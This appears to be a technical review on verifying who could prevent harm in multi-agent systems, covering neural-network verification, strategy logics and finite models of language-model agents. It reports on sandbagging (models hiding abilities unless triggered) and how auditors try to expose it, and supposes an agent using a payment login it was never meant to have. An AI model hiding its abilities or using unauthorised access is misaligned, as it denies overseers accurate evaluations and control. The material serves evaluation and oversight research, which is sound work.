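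The result also depends on which replacements the engineer allows. The case study excluded cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because a car that never moves is safe but useless. C's winning strategy is useless in the same way, since it cancels every order, and a company that needs to buy things would not deploy such an agent. If the engineer excludes this strategy, C can no longer prevent the harm, and all four harmful outcomes become voids.

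Under the replacement reading, responsibility seems to lie with whoever selected or built the agent. Cano Córdoba and colleagues similarly suggest holding manufacturers of intentionally harmful agents to a higher standard than manufacturers whose agents cause harm through negligence or accident.

The table below applies all four readings to one case. C has a working cancel tool but always orders under its current prompt, and its software always picks the top-scoring token. A revised prompt would make C cancel every time. A and B can order or hold, as before.

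| Reading | C's actions | Harmful outcomes | Voids | Who had the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | order, hold, cancel | 4 | 0 | C, if its network can select "cancel" |
| Probability | order | 3 | 3 | no agent in the game |
| Elicitation | order, cancel | 3 | 0 | whoever writes C's prompt |
| Replacement | order, hold, cancel | 4 | 0 | whoever chose C |

If C always held instead, the probability reading would leave one harmful outcome and no voids. A could keep the system within budget by holding, because in the model C would always hold too. Under this reading, A's power depends entirely on C's habits, which could change with the next prompt, so the permission reading is safer for agents that might interfere.

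Three of the four rows point outside the game, but adding the developer as another agent would make every system void-free, because a developer can always prevent every harm by refusing to deploy the system. The engineer learns more by checking the agents alone and recording separately who controls their prompts, settings and weights.

### Measuring an agent's repertoire

Under any of these readings, someone has to find out which actions satisfy it. The permissions in force give an upper bound on what A can do, provided that software enforces them and the engineer knows what each permitted action can cause. A line in A's prompt that forbids direct payments does not set such a bound, because A's network might not follow it. Removing the payment tool is a stronger restriction, but it achieves little if A can send email and the supplier accepts emailed orders. The effects of sending an email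 depend on everyone who might read it.

An agent can also do things its designers didn't intend. Suppose the company tests A in a closed environment, and in 40 of 100 runs A finds and uses a payment login that nobody meant it to have. A retrained version does so in 3 of 100. That would be a large improvement, but it wouldn't shorten the may list, because the retrained A might still use the login.

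For a lower bound, the engineer needs to see the agent succeed. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) describes a systematic way to do this when a simulator is available. The procedure queries an agent whose inner workings are unknown and uses the responses to rule out candidate descriptions of when each capability works and what it does. The descriptions use a vocabulary fixed beforehand, so the procedure cannot report an effect such as "the supplier ships before payment" if the vocabulary has no term for it.

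Language models can also sandbag, meaning they perform below their real ability during a test. Sandbagging can produce false voids if C does it and hide real ones if A does.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well evaluators can uncover such hidden abilities. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, underperforming unless their input contained a secret trigger. A blue team had to find those two. In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified only one of the five models correctly. It cleared one sandbagger, Cedar, and suspected all three benign models. Much of the error came from prompting, which improved some benign models more than Cedar, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task.

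In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration exposed Cedar, and later analysis showed that it would have exposed the other sandbagger, Oak, on the one test where Oak underperformed. But the team classified only two of the five models correctly. The team ran out of time to train Oak on that test, and training also improved some benign models.

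The size of the improvement from training also matters. Training raised Oak's score on a set of computer-security challenges by about 35 percentage points, but the secret trigger raised it by only 13, so training did more than reveal hidden ability. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after seeing one winning game. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves. An engineer who took this as proof that the models could already win would be mistaking a newly taught action for one that was available before training.

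Failure to elicit an action is weaker evidence still. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark, found that steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, failed to recover hidden abilities. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tried a different form of steering on eleven models. It recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the models' performance when hiding their abilities and when answering honestly on multiple-choice questions. It also recovered 94% and 99% on two of the benchmark's models, but only 44% on a third. The earlier technique had therefore missed abilities the models already had. The new technique also failed on models with an added defence that keeps redirecting their internal activity.

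These experiments are also easier than the engineer's task, because the researchers knew that a hidden ability existed. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes the two standard designs, in which researchers either train a model to do well only when it sees a trigger or instruct it in the prompt to do badly. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be harder to elicit abilities from models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

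No one can try every input either. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) points out that the worst behaviour found by varying inputs is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Tests can also miss rare behaviour by chance. If A makes no direct payment in 3,000 independent test runs, its true rate of direct payments could still be as high as 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that limit applies only to situations like those tested.

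For the must and may lists, this evidence suggests the following rules, which again are an inference:

- An action goes on C's must list if C reliably takes it when told to, with the weights and settings it will have in use, in every situation that the model state covers.
- An action that C takes only occasionally, or only after extra training, goes on the may list.
- An action that nobody has observed stays on the may list unless software blocks it.

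The first rule uses an instruction as a substitute for "trying", so List's objection to the conditional reading also applies to it. A verdict based on this rule means that C could have prevented the harm if someone had told it to. It doesn't establish whether C or the person who gave no such instruction is to blame.

### Limiting the preventer to simple strategies

An agent may be able to take each action in a strategy but unable to carry out the strategy as a whole. Under the usual definition, a strategy can depend on the entire history of the game, and a plan with thousands of exceptions counts as much as a plan with one rule. Natural-strategy logic counts only plans that are simple enough to carry out.

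*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) defines a natural strategy without memory as an ordered list of rules. Each rule pairs a condition with an action, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. The last condition is always true, so the agent always has an action. The complexity of a strategy is the size of its conditions, for example the number of symbols in them, and a group's strategies together must stay within a bound *k*. Agents outside the group have no such limit, which fits the rule for voids of being strict about the preventer and generous about everyone else.

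In the one-round purchasing game, C needs only the rule "always: cancel", with complexity 1. If C moves last and can see the other orders, it has a more useful strategy:

1. If A ordered and B ordered, cancel.
2. Otherwise, hold.

The strategy's complexity is 4, counting "A ordered", "and", "B ordered" and the final always-true condition. With *k* = 3, C could still prevent overspending by always cancelling, but not with this strategy. Raising *k* never removes a strategy, so it can eliminate voids but never create them. An engineer can therefore report the smallest *k* at which a system has no voids, which is more informative than reporting only whether it has any.

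The search for strategies quickly becomes very large. Aruta and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of memoryless strategies that grows as (p + b)^(k²) × a^k, where p is the number of basic facts, b the number of logical connectives and a the number of actions. With p + b = 8 and three actions, the bound is about 37,000 for *k* = 2 and 3.6 billion for *k* = 3. To avoid listing every strategy, they have a language model propose strategies and a model checker test them. The combined system reached 92% accuracy on a new collection of 4,211 problems. If the checker accepts a strategy, the group has it. If the language model proposes nothing that works, a strategy may still exist, so the engineer needs an exhaustive search before declaring a void.

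Natural strategies were designed with human limits in mind, and a short rule is not necessarily easy for a neural network to follow. C might follow a complicated purchasing policy well and still miscount two orders in a long email thread. But a short list of rules is still useful in practice, because an engineer can put it in C's prompt and measure how reliably C follows it. If C follows the rules reliably and the company then deploys C without them, the company had a tested way to prevent the overspending and chose not to use it.

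## How can a finite game be built from a neural-network agent?

Prompting and sampling show only what an agent does on the inputs someone tries. If the network is small and its weights are available, an engineer can instead calculate what it does on every input in a given range. This is easiest when the network is used only for perception and written rules determine the agent's actions.

*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) defines agents of this kind, called neural-symbolic agents. An agent's state has a private part, such as its speed, and a percept, which is the output of a feed-forward network (one that passes numbers through layers and keeps no memory). A written protocol lists the actions available to the agent in each state. At every step, all the agents act at once, written rules update the private states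 and the environment, and the networks compute new percepts.

Suppose C, the purchasing agent that can cancel orders, uses such a network to read scanned order forms. The company's rules let C cancel only when the percept is "order". The company wrote these rules, so it knows which actions each percept allows, but it doesn't know whether some unusual scan would make the network output "blank" and so prevent C from cancelling. Brightness and angle vary continuously, so nobody can check every possible scan individually.

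### Writing a network as inequalities

Akintunde and colleagues describe the states with inequalities instead of listing them, then use a solver to search for a state that satisfies all the inequalities. This works if every part of the system is piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs divide into finitely many pieces and it follows a linear formula on each. The most common building block of networks, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), is piecewise linear. It computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs *y* = max(0, *z*).

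A linear program cannot express this maximum exactly, because the unit follows one formula when *z* is negative and another when it is positive. A mixed-integer linear program can, because some of its variables must be whole numbers. Here a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, records which formula applies. If *z* always lies between −L and U, with L and U positive, four inequalities describe the unit exactly:

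- *y* ≥ 0
- *y* ≥ *z*
- *y* ≤ *z* + L(1 − δ)
- *y* ≤ Uδ

They follow from the "big-M" method, a general rule that the paper uses to encode if-then statements.

For example, a unit might compute *z* = 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 1, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the brightness of two patches of the form, each between 0 and 1. Then *z* lies between −2 and 3, so L = 2 and U = 3. If *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.5, *z* is 1.5. Setting δ = 0 would require *y* ≤ 0, which contradicts *y* ≥ 1.5, so δ must be 1 and the inequalities leave only *y* = 1.5. If *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 1, *z* is −1. Setting δ = 1 would require *y* ≤ −1, which contradicts *y* ≥ 0, so δ must be 0 and *y* is 0.

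Each δ can double the number of cases a solver has to consider, so good bounds on *z* save a lot of work. For example, if *x*₂ never exceeds 0.3, then *z* is at least 0.1, so the unit always outputs *z* and needs no δ.

### Writing a claim about ability as a set of programs

To test whether C can prevent overspending, the solver looks for a counterexample, which is a scan where, for each action open to C, A and B have a joint reply that leads to overspending. C has up to three actions, and A and B have four joint replies. There are 4³ = 64 ways to assign a reply to each of C's actions, and each assignment gives one mixed-integer program in which the scan is the unknown.

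If any of the 64 programs has a solution, that solution contains a scan that C's network misreads. If none has a solution, C can prevent overspending on every scan in the range. The 64 programs therefore cover infinitely many start states. The game now has finitely many actions and steps, but its states are still continuous.

The number of steps must be fixed in advance because the problem is undecidable without a limit, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. Akintunde and colleagues prove that, within this limit, their procedure returns "false" exactly when the claim fails in some initial state. One version of the procedure solves the programs separately, so a computer can work on several at once. The other combines them into one large program, with extra 0-or-1 variables that select the replies.

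The paper also proves that the problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input. It also proves that the problem lies in coNEXPTIME, which means that every false claim has a refutation that a computer can check in exponential time. The exact difficulty between these bounds remains open. In practice, the main obstacle is the number of steps, because the size of the single program can grow exponentially with it.

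### Two aircraft near a collision

Akintunde and colleagues tested their tool on VerticalCAS, a prototype system that advises pilots how to avoid collisions. Two aircraft, the "ownship" and the "intruder", each carry nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has four inputs, seven hidden layers of 45 units, and nine outputs that score the possible next advisories. The advisory and the aircraft's current climb rate determine which accelerations the pilot may choose. In the experiment, the pilot had two to choose from at a time.

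The question was whether the ownship has a strategy that puts the aircraft more than 100 feet apart vertically after a given number of one-second steps. At the start, the ownship was descending and the intruder was climbing, less than 100 feet apart. The table gives the single-program version's running time in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

| Intruder's height relative to the ownship | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
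|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 feet below | 0.04 | 0.53 | 303 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| 10 feet above | 0.08 | 4.17 | 994 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| 50 feet above | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 3.20 | 9.63 |
| 90 feet above | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 3.40 | 9.22 |

With separate programs, no start finished four steps within the hour, because the encoding rules require a counterexample to give the intruder a reply to every sequence of ownship actions. If the ownship and the intruder each have two actions, there are 4 programs for one step, 64 for two, 16,384 for three and more than a billion for four.

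The tool also checked a weaker claim, that the intruder has no strategy for keeping the aircraft out of the safe zone. For one step, this means the ownship has some acceleration that leads to safety whatever the intruder does, though the right one may depend on the intruder's simultaneous choice. This claim was easier to check, and the separate programs settled it for three steps from all four starts. But responsibility requires the stronger claim, because an agent that must guess the other's move cannot prevent the harm.

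The verdicts cover a narrow range of encounters. Each row of the table allows the starting height to vary by two feet either way and fixes everything else, including both climb rates and the 25 seconds left until the aircraft meet horizontally. The solver also tolerates errors of up to one millionth in its constraints, so the software is not quite as exact as the theorem.

### Dividing a continuous world into regions

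Another approach produces a finite list of states. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, study two agents that move through a continuous environment and perceive it through classifiers, which are networks that assign each input to one of finitely many classes. An agent's private state can also change at random. A classifier divides the environment into regions, each containing points that give the same percept. If the classifier is a ReLU network, these regions have flat sides, so a computer can store them as lists of linear inequalities.

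The percept regions alone are usually too coarse to serve as the states of a game. Two cars in the same region may make the same move and end up in different regions, because one started closer to the boundary. The solver therefore keeps splitting regions while it computes how well each agent can do from them. It starts by giving every region the value 0 and then repeats three steps:

1. Split the regions until, for each joint action, all points in a region earn the same reward and lead to places with the same current values, with the same probabilities.
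2. Pick one point in each region and solve the one-round game there, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the places it leads to.
3. Give the whole region the result as its new value, and stop if the values have hardly changed.

The second step is to solve a small linear program. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with matching pennies, in which player 1 wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If player 1 shows heads with probability *x*₁ and tails with probability *x*₂, the program maximises *v*, the average payoff player 1 can guarantee, subject to *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≥ *v*, *x*₂ − *x*₁ ≥ *v* and *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1. The solution is to show each side half the time, which gives *v* = 0.

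Yan and colleagues solved a parking game this way. A red car and a blue car move in a square 4 units wide with two parking spots. A classifier assigns each car's position to one of 16 grid cells. On each turn a car moves half a unit up, down, left or right, or parks if it appears to have reached a spot. The red car starts with one spot as its target. If both cars are heading for that spot and the blue car appears closer, the red car switches targets with probability 0.5.

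The red car earns 1,000 for reaching its target alone, 500 for reaching it when the blue car is in the same cell, and −1,000 if the two share any other cell. The blue car aims to minimize this score. Rewards lose 40% of their value with each step of delay.

The solver stopped after 46 rounds, which took 3,825 seconds. By then it had divided each car's square into an 8 × 8 grid. That makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 regions for each of the red car's two targets, or 8,192 in total. These regions are the states of a finite game that stands in for the continuous one.

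Some of the resulting moves look strange because the solver maximises the score, which is not the same as preventing the crash. In one area, the red car cannot avoid a crash, so it drives away from the blue car to delay the crash, because a later crash lowers the score less. In another, it moves to trigger the random change of target.

The solved game also used a linear classifier, whose boundaries were straight grid lines, rather than a neural network in the usual sense. Yan and colleagues computed the regions of a ReLU classifier with one hidden layer of ten units, but did not report solving the game with it. The case study therefore shows that the region method works, but gives little idea of how much computation it would need with a realistic network.

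*Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper, allows any fixed number of agents with separate goals. It models the two aircraft again and adds each pilot's trust in the advisories, which changes at random on a scale from 1 to 4. The paper looks for equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium helps predict what agents with known goals will do, but it does not show what each agent could guarantee.

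### Checking for voids over a fixed number of steps

Neither research group discusses responsibility, but the logic that Akintunde and colleagues use can express a void check over a fixed number of steps. The following construction is an inference from their definitions. A state counts as safe if the harm has not occurred there.

- Agent *a* **can protect** a state for 0 steps if the state is safe. It can protect a state for *k* steps if the state is safe and *a* has an action after which, whatever the others do, it can protect the next state for *k* − 1 steps.
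- A state is **clear** for 0 steps if it is safe. It is clear for *k* steps if some agent can protect it for *k* steps, or if it is safe and every joint action leads to a state that is clear for *k* − 1 steps.

The system has no void within *k* steps if and only if every start state is clear for *k* steps. In the purchasing example with *k* = 1, C can protect every start state in which its network reads the form correctly. If the network misreads the form, C cannot cancel, no agent can protect the state, and some joint actions overspend. That start state is not clear, and the solver returns the scan as evidence.

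With the region method, an engineer can answer the same question without limiting the number of steps. The engineer gives harmful states a reward of −1 and all others 0, then has one agent play against all the others, treated as a single opponent. If the value of a region is exactly 0, the agent has a strategy that rules out harm from there. But the solver only approximates the values, and Yan and colleagues note that their stopping rule does not guarantee the result's accuracy. Unlikely or distant harm gives a value just below 0, which is hard to distinguish from 0.

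Both methods can overstate what an agent is able to prevent. Yan and colleagues let a strategy depend on the exact state of the environment, so the red car can react to the blue car's coordinates even though its classifier outputs only a cell. Akintunde and colleagues also do not require strategies to be uniform. As with any check that assumes fully informed agents, any void found is real, but a "void-free" result may be wrong.

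### When the network also chooses the action

In the systems above, a person wrote the action lists, but many learned agents use a network for the whole path from observation to action. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) studies such agents with feed-forward ReLU networks. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) studies agents with memory, using recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers from each step to the next.

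Hosseini and colleagues check properties in linear temporal logic, which describes what happens along every run, such as "the pole always stays balanced" or "the agent eventually reaches a landmark and remains there". The logic can't express "this agent has a strategy", but that isn't necessary here, because each network fixes its agent's action once the observations and the initial memory are given. After the start, only the environment's behavior can vary.

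The software first tries a fast method that tracks the lowest and highest value each unit can take. For example, a recurrent unit might output *z* = max(0, *y*₁ − *y*₂ + previous *z*), where *y*₁ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁) and *y*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂). The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and *z* starts at 0. The fast method bounds *y*₁ and *y*₂ separately. Since *y*₁ can be as high as 1 and *y*₂ as low as 0, it allows for *z* growing by as much as 1 per step. This proves that *z* is at most 2 after two steps, but after three steps the bound is 3, so the method can't determine whether *z* is still at most 2.

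*y*₂ is never smaller than *y*₁, so *z* always stays at 0. The fast method does not detect this because it ignores the fact that *y*₁ and *y*₂ depend on the same inputs. A mixed-integer program includes this dependence and gives the exact answer. Hosseini and colleagues use the fast bounds to remove as many 0-or-1 variables as possible before they run the exact solver.

No algorithm can settle every case for properties without a time limit, so the software looks for evidence that settles some. To prove that a property always holds, it searches for an invariant, which is a set of states that includes every start state, that no step can leave, and whose states all satisfy the property. To disprove that an event eventually happens, it searches for a run that returns to an earlier state without the event occurring, because the system could repeat that loop forever.

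One test involved balancing a pole on a cart. The software proved that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced forever at each of four limits on its angle. Each proof took under 12 seconds. A network with a single layer of 32 units was much harder to verify, so the number of units is a poor guide to difficulty. One check took 41 seconds, another took about two hours, and the other two exceeded the time limit of 10,000 seconds.

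The largest network in the paper, with two recurrent layers of 32 units, controlled a simulated lunar lander. Checking the lander's angle after ten steps took between 396 and 553 seconds, roughly a quarter of the time the best earlier method needed. For the largest group, which had four agents with two recurrent layers of eight units each, the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The team replaced the trigonometric functions in the simulated physics with piecewise-linear approximations, so the proofs hold for the approximated physics.

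A void requires harm, so if such a check proves that harm never occurs, the system has no voids. If harm can occur, the check does not show who could have prevented it, because a network with fixed behaviour has no alternative actions.

The same solvers can still help the engineer draw up the must and may lists by replacing some of the testing with proof. None of these papers does this, but it requires only a standard check in network verification of whether any input in a given range produces a given output.

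For the may list, the engineer uses the solver to check whether any input makes the network choose the action. Suppose A's network chooses direct payment when the output *y* of the ReLU unit described earlier exceeds 3.5. That output never exceeds 3, so the solver finds no input and the engineer can remove direct payment from the list. If the threshold is 2.5 instead, the solver returns an input such as *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, and direct payment stays on the list.

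For the must list, suppose C's network has an extra input for an instruction to cancel. The engineer uses the solver to search the model state for a situation in which C receives the instruction and does something else. If the solver finds none, C can cancel in every situation in that state. If the network has memory, the search must also cover every memory C might have at that point.

These proofs cover only which outputs the network can choose, not what each output can cause.

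### How far this is from a language model

Each aircraft network has 315 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters. A language model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 77,000 times larger. The agent groups are also small: two aircraft, two cars, and four agents in the landmark task. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, treat the number of agents as a parameter, so one analysis can cover systems with any number of neural-symbolic agents. This does not make a large network easier to encode.

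Faster solvers would narrow the gap in size, but a game is harder to check than a single network. Verifying one network requires encoding it once. In the aircraft game, a five-step counterexample contains 62 later states, and reaching each one requires evaluating a network for both aircraft.

Language models also fit the encoding badly because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and this operation is not piecewise linear. An engineer could approximate it with linear pieces, but the verdict would apply to the real model only if the engineer also bounded the approximation error.

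Describing the inputs is harder still. Two inequalities can describe a range of heights or brightness levels, but nobody has a comparable description of "every email thread a supplier might send". The outputs are also hard to describe, because a language model can write any command its tools accept, whereas the aircraft networks score nine advisories and a person wrote down what each one permits.

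## How can a finite model be built from a language-model agent?

A language model is far too large to encode as inequalities, but an engineer can build a finite model of the agent without looking inside the network. The engineer can query the language model for its action in every state of a simulated task, or fit a model to logs of the agent's past actions. The engineer can also describe only the harness and assume that the language model might take any action the harness permits.

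### Asking the language model in every state

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that queries a language model one state at a time. The engineer writes the task as a Markov decision process, and two short programs connect it to the language model. A prompt encoder turns each state, such as a taxi's position and remaining fuel, into a text prompt for the name of an action. An action parser then finds the action in the answer, or uses a default if there is no valid one.

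The tool starts in the initial state and then works through a loop:

1. Encode the state as a prompt and send it to the language model.
2. Parse the answer into an action.
3. Add every state that this action can lead to, with its probability.
4. Go to a state that the tool has not yet queried, and stop when none is left.

The language model's answers settle every choice, so the result is a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no choices. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability of harm. The tool builds only the states that the agent can reach, which keeps the chain small.

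The team tested five small open-weight models on three simple tasks. In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a 4 × 4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee without falling into one of four holes. Each move goes in the chosen direction a third of the time and slips sideways otherwise. The other tasks are driving a taxi without running out of fuel and trading shares without going bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure in each task.

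| Agent | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into a hole | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Small network trained on the task | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral never falls into a hole on the ice, but this is less impressive than it looks because it never reaches the frisbee either. Its chain has four states and ten transitions. On this map, the only way to stay within four cells and never risk a hole is to choose "up" in every cell of the top row, bumping into the edge or sliding sideways forever.

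Generating the language model's answers takes nearly all the computing time. DeepSeek-R1 needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, probably because it reasons at length before it answers. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than these five, so the scores are out of date, but the procedure would be the same.

The method assumes the agent has no memory. The prompt describes only the current state, whereas a deployed agent usually also reads the conversation so far. An engineer could include the history in the state, but the number of states would grow quickly. With three actions per step, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible action histories after ten steps, and each needs its own query.

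The tool also fixes the random seeds, so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, makes a similar assumption for systems of several language-model agents, and notes that some workflow software enforces it by replaying recorded answers. Replay doesn't show what the model would output if it were run on the same prompt again.

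The larger problem for responsibility is that the chain has only one action per state, so any harm in it is automatically a void, as in the earlier model of the purchasing agents under fixed settings. Storm could calculate that the system overspends with probability 0.97, but it could not determine from the chain whether anyone could have prevented the overspending.

The same tool can test whether cancelling belongs on C's must list if the engineer tells C to cancel, instead of asking it to choose an action, and checks that the parser finds "cancel" in the answer. The tool would also have to visit more states, because C needs to be able to cancel in every state that A and B could bring about, including those they normally avoid.

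### Fitting a model to logs

Companies often have thousands of logged runs of an agent but no written model of its task. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) turns such logs into a finite automaton, a diagram of states with labelled transitions between them. The method first reduces each logged message to a short activity label, usually the name of the tool the agent called.

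Suppose that A's log contains 100 runs in which A reads a request, checks the budget and then does something about it:

| Activities in the run | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| read, check, order | 59 |
| read, check, hold | 38 |
| read, check, read, order | 2 |
| read, check, pay supplier directly | 1 |

The procedure has three steps:

- **Build a prefix tree.** Every distinct beginning of a run gets its own state. This log produces eight states, including one for "read" and another for "read, check, read".
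- **Merge by last activity.** All states that the agent reaches by the same activity become one. The two "read" states merge, as do the two "order" states, which leaves six: one for each of the five activities, plus the start.
- **Remove rare transitions.** The procedure drops any transition that occurs exactly once in the whole log, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The merge adds behaviour that was never observed. The automaton now allows "read, order", in which A never checks the budget, because some run began with "read" and some run went from "read" to "order". The last step removes the transition from "check" to "pay" because it was observed only once, so no path leads to the "pay" state any more.

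Ignoring a one-off digression is sensible when predicting an agent's next step, but it can invalidate a void check, because a single action can change the result. In the purchasing system, A's direct payment turned every harmful outcome into a void.

Cho and colleagues applied the procedure to twelve public datasets, including logs of coding, web-browsing and customer-service agents. The automata had only 7 to 43 states and took less than a second each to build. They could follow at least 99.7% of the activities in runs that hadn't been used to build them. In a further test on eight of the datasets, they rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real runs whose steps had been shuffled.

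On tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, one automaton built from the runs of four language models could replay each model's runs perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the harness shapes the pattern of behaviour more than the language model does. If that holds generally, an engineer could keep much of a finite model after switching to a new language model.

Perfect replay is weak evidence for this, though. Merging preserves every run used to build the automaton, so an automaton built from four models' runs will tend to fit all four. The separate automata for the four models are stronger evidence, because they had nearly the same states and shared 80% to 92% of their transitions. But a void check also depends on the other 8% to 20%.

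These automata also leave out most of what an action does. Orders within the budget and orders over it both lead to the state "order", so "overspent" is undefined in that state. Consistent with this, Cho and colleagues found that how well the automaton replays a run predicts failure no better than chance. Adding details for each state, such as message lengths and error rates, greatly improved the predictions.

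### Why more logs do not reveal the true automaton

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that a learner who sees only examples of what a system does cannot, in general, identify the system, even with an unlimited supply of examples. Suppose that in its logged runs, A checks the budget one, two or three times before it orders. The true automaton might allow at most three checks, or it might allow any number. If the limit is three, a learner who guesses "any number" will never see an example that proves the guess wrong, because logs contain only runs that happened. A learner who always guesses the highest number seen so far will never stop revising the guess if there is no limit.

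Cho and colleagues therefore aim at something more modest. They want to recover which activities directly follow which, and they prove how many runs this takes. Let *r* be the number of transitions to find and suppose that each appears in a run with probability at least *p*. If the runs are independent, the derivation takes three lines:

- The chance that *N* runs all miss a particular transition is at most (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−*Np*).
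- The chance that they miss at least one of the *r* transitions is at most *r* e^(−*Np*).
- To keep this below *d*, it is enough that *N* ≥ (1/*p*) ln(*r*/*d*).

For the coding agent SWE-agent, *r* is 51. With *p* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.05, the formula gives 100 × ln(1,020), or about 693 runs. Real runs are not quite independent, and in the team's measurements this raised the number needed by about 11% on average.

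The bound guarantees only that each transition appears at least once, but the procedure normally removes transitions that appear only once. By the same reasoning, about 920 runs are enough for each transition to appear in at least two runs.

A more serious difficulty is that the engineer has to assume a value for *p*, the frequency of the rarest transition. If A pays directly in one run out of a thousand, 693 runs have a 50% chance of containing no direct payment and a further 35% chance of containing exactly one, which the filter would normally remove. Catching behaviour that rare takes about 6,900 runs, or about 69,000 if it occurs in one run out of ten thousand. No number of runs will reveal behaviour that occurs only in situations the logs never include, such as A receiving an email from a supplier who is trying to manipulate it.

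### Adding probabilities and testing the fit

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) introduces TraceToChain, which fits a Markov chain to an agent's logs. It groups similar steps into states and adds two end states, success and failure. It estimates each transition probability from counts, adding 1 to every count so that a transition missing from the logs does not get probability zero. If the agent visited a state *n* times and there are *m* ordinary states, a transition from that state that never occurred gets the probability 1/(*n* + *m* + 2).

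With 100 visits and five states, smoothing gives an unobserved transition a probability of 1/107, or about 0.9%. This figure depends only on the number of visits and states, so it is not evidence that the agent ever makes the transition. Smoothing also covers only transitions between states that appear in the logs, so if A has never used a tool, the model has no state for the result of using it.

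A Markov chain assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. TraceToChain has two tests for this:

- The Akaike information criterion (AIC) compares the chain with a second one in which the next step also depends on the previous state. With log-likelihoods ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ and numbers of parameters k₁ and k₂, the difference is Δ = 2(k₂ − k₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁). The simpler chain passes if Δ is positive, which means that the extra memory does not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters.
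- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares how many steps successful runs really took with how many the chain predicts.

The AIC test was essential. In all 15 simulated datasets where the agent's next step depended on the two previous states, the KS test accepted a one-step chain and the AIC test rejected it. Both tests accepted the one-step chain in all 30 datasets generated by such a chain.

This kind of error would distort a responsibility model. Suppose that C cancels exactly when the last two messages were both orders. In a chain whose state records only the latest message, C will appear to cancel after some orders and not others by chance, so a dependable safeguard will look unreliable.

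Whether real agents pass these tests is still open. TraceToChain also did well on simulated logs for seven agent frameworks, where its predicted success curves were off by at most 5.3 percentage points on held-out runs. But these runs were generated from known chains, and the paper leaves tests on raw logs from real benchmarks to future work.

Certifying a fitted chain can also take far more data than teams usually collect. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) learn Markov chains for simulated household agents, building each state from true-or-false facts such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". They also smooth the counts, but only for transitions that the engineer's rules allow. They would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the task, to estimate the probability of staying safe with 95% confidence and an error of at most 10 percentage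 points. They used 30 per task because they wanted to test whether a roughly estimated chain could still give useful warnings.

Even a certified chain would not settle a void check, because an estimate accurate to within 10 percentage points cannot distinguish an agent that always prevents harm from one that fails in a tenth of its runs. Wang and colleagues also note that their bound covers errors from limited data but not errors from badly chosen states.

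### Leaving the choice of tools open

All these fitted chains and automata describe how the agent usually behaves. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a game by fixing only the results of each tool and leaving the choice of tool open. A model checker can then find the lowest probability of failure that any strategy for choosing tools could achieve.

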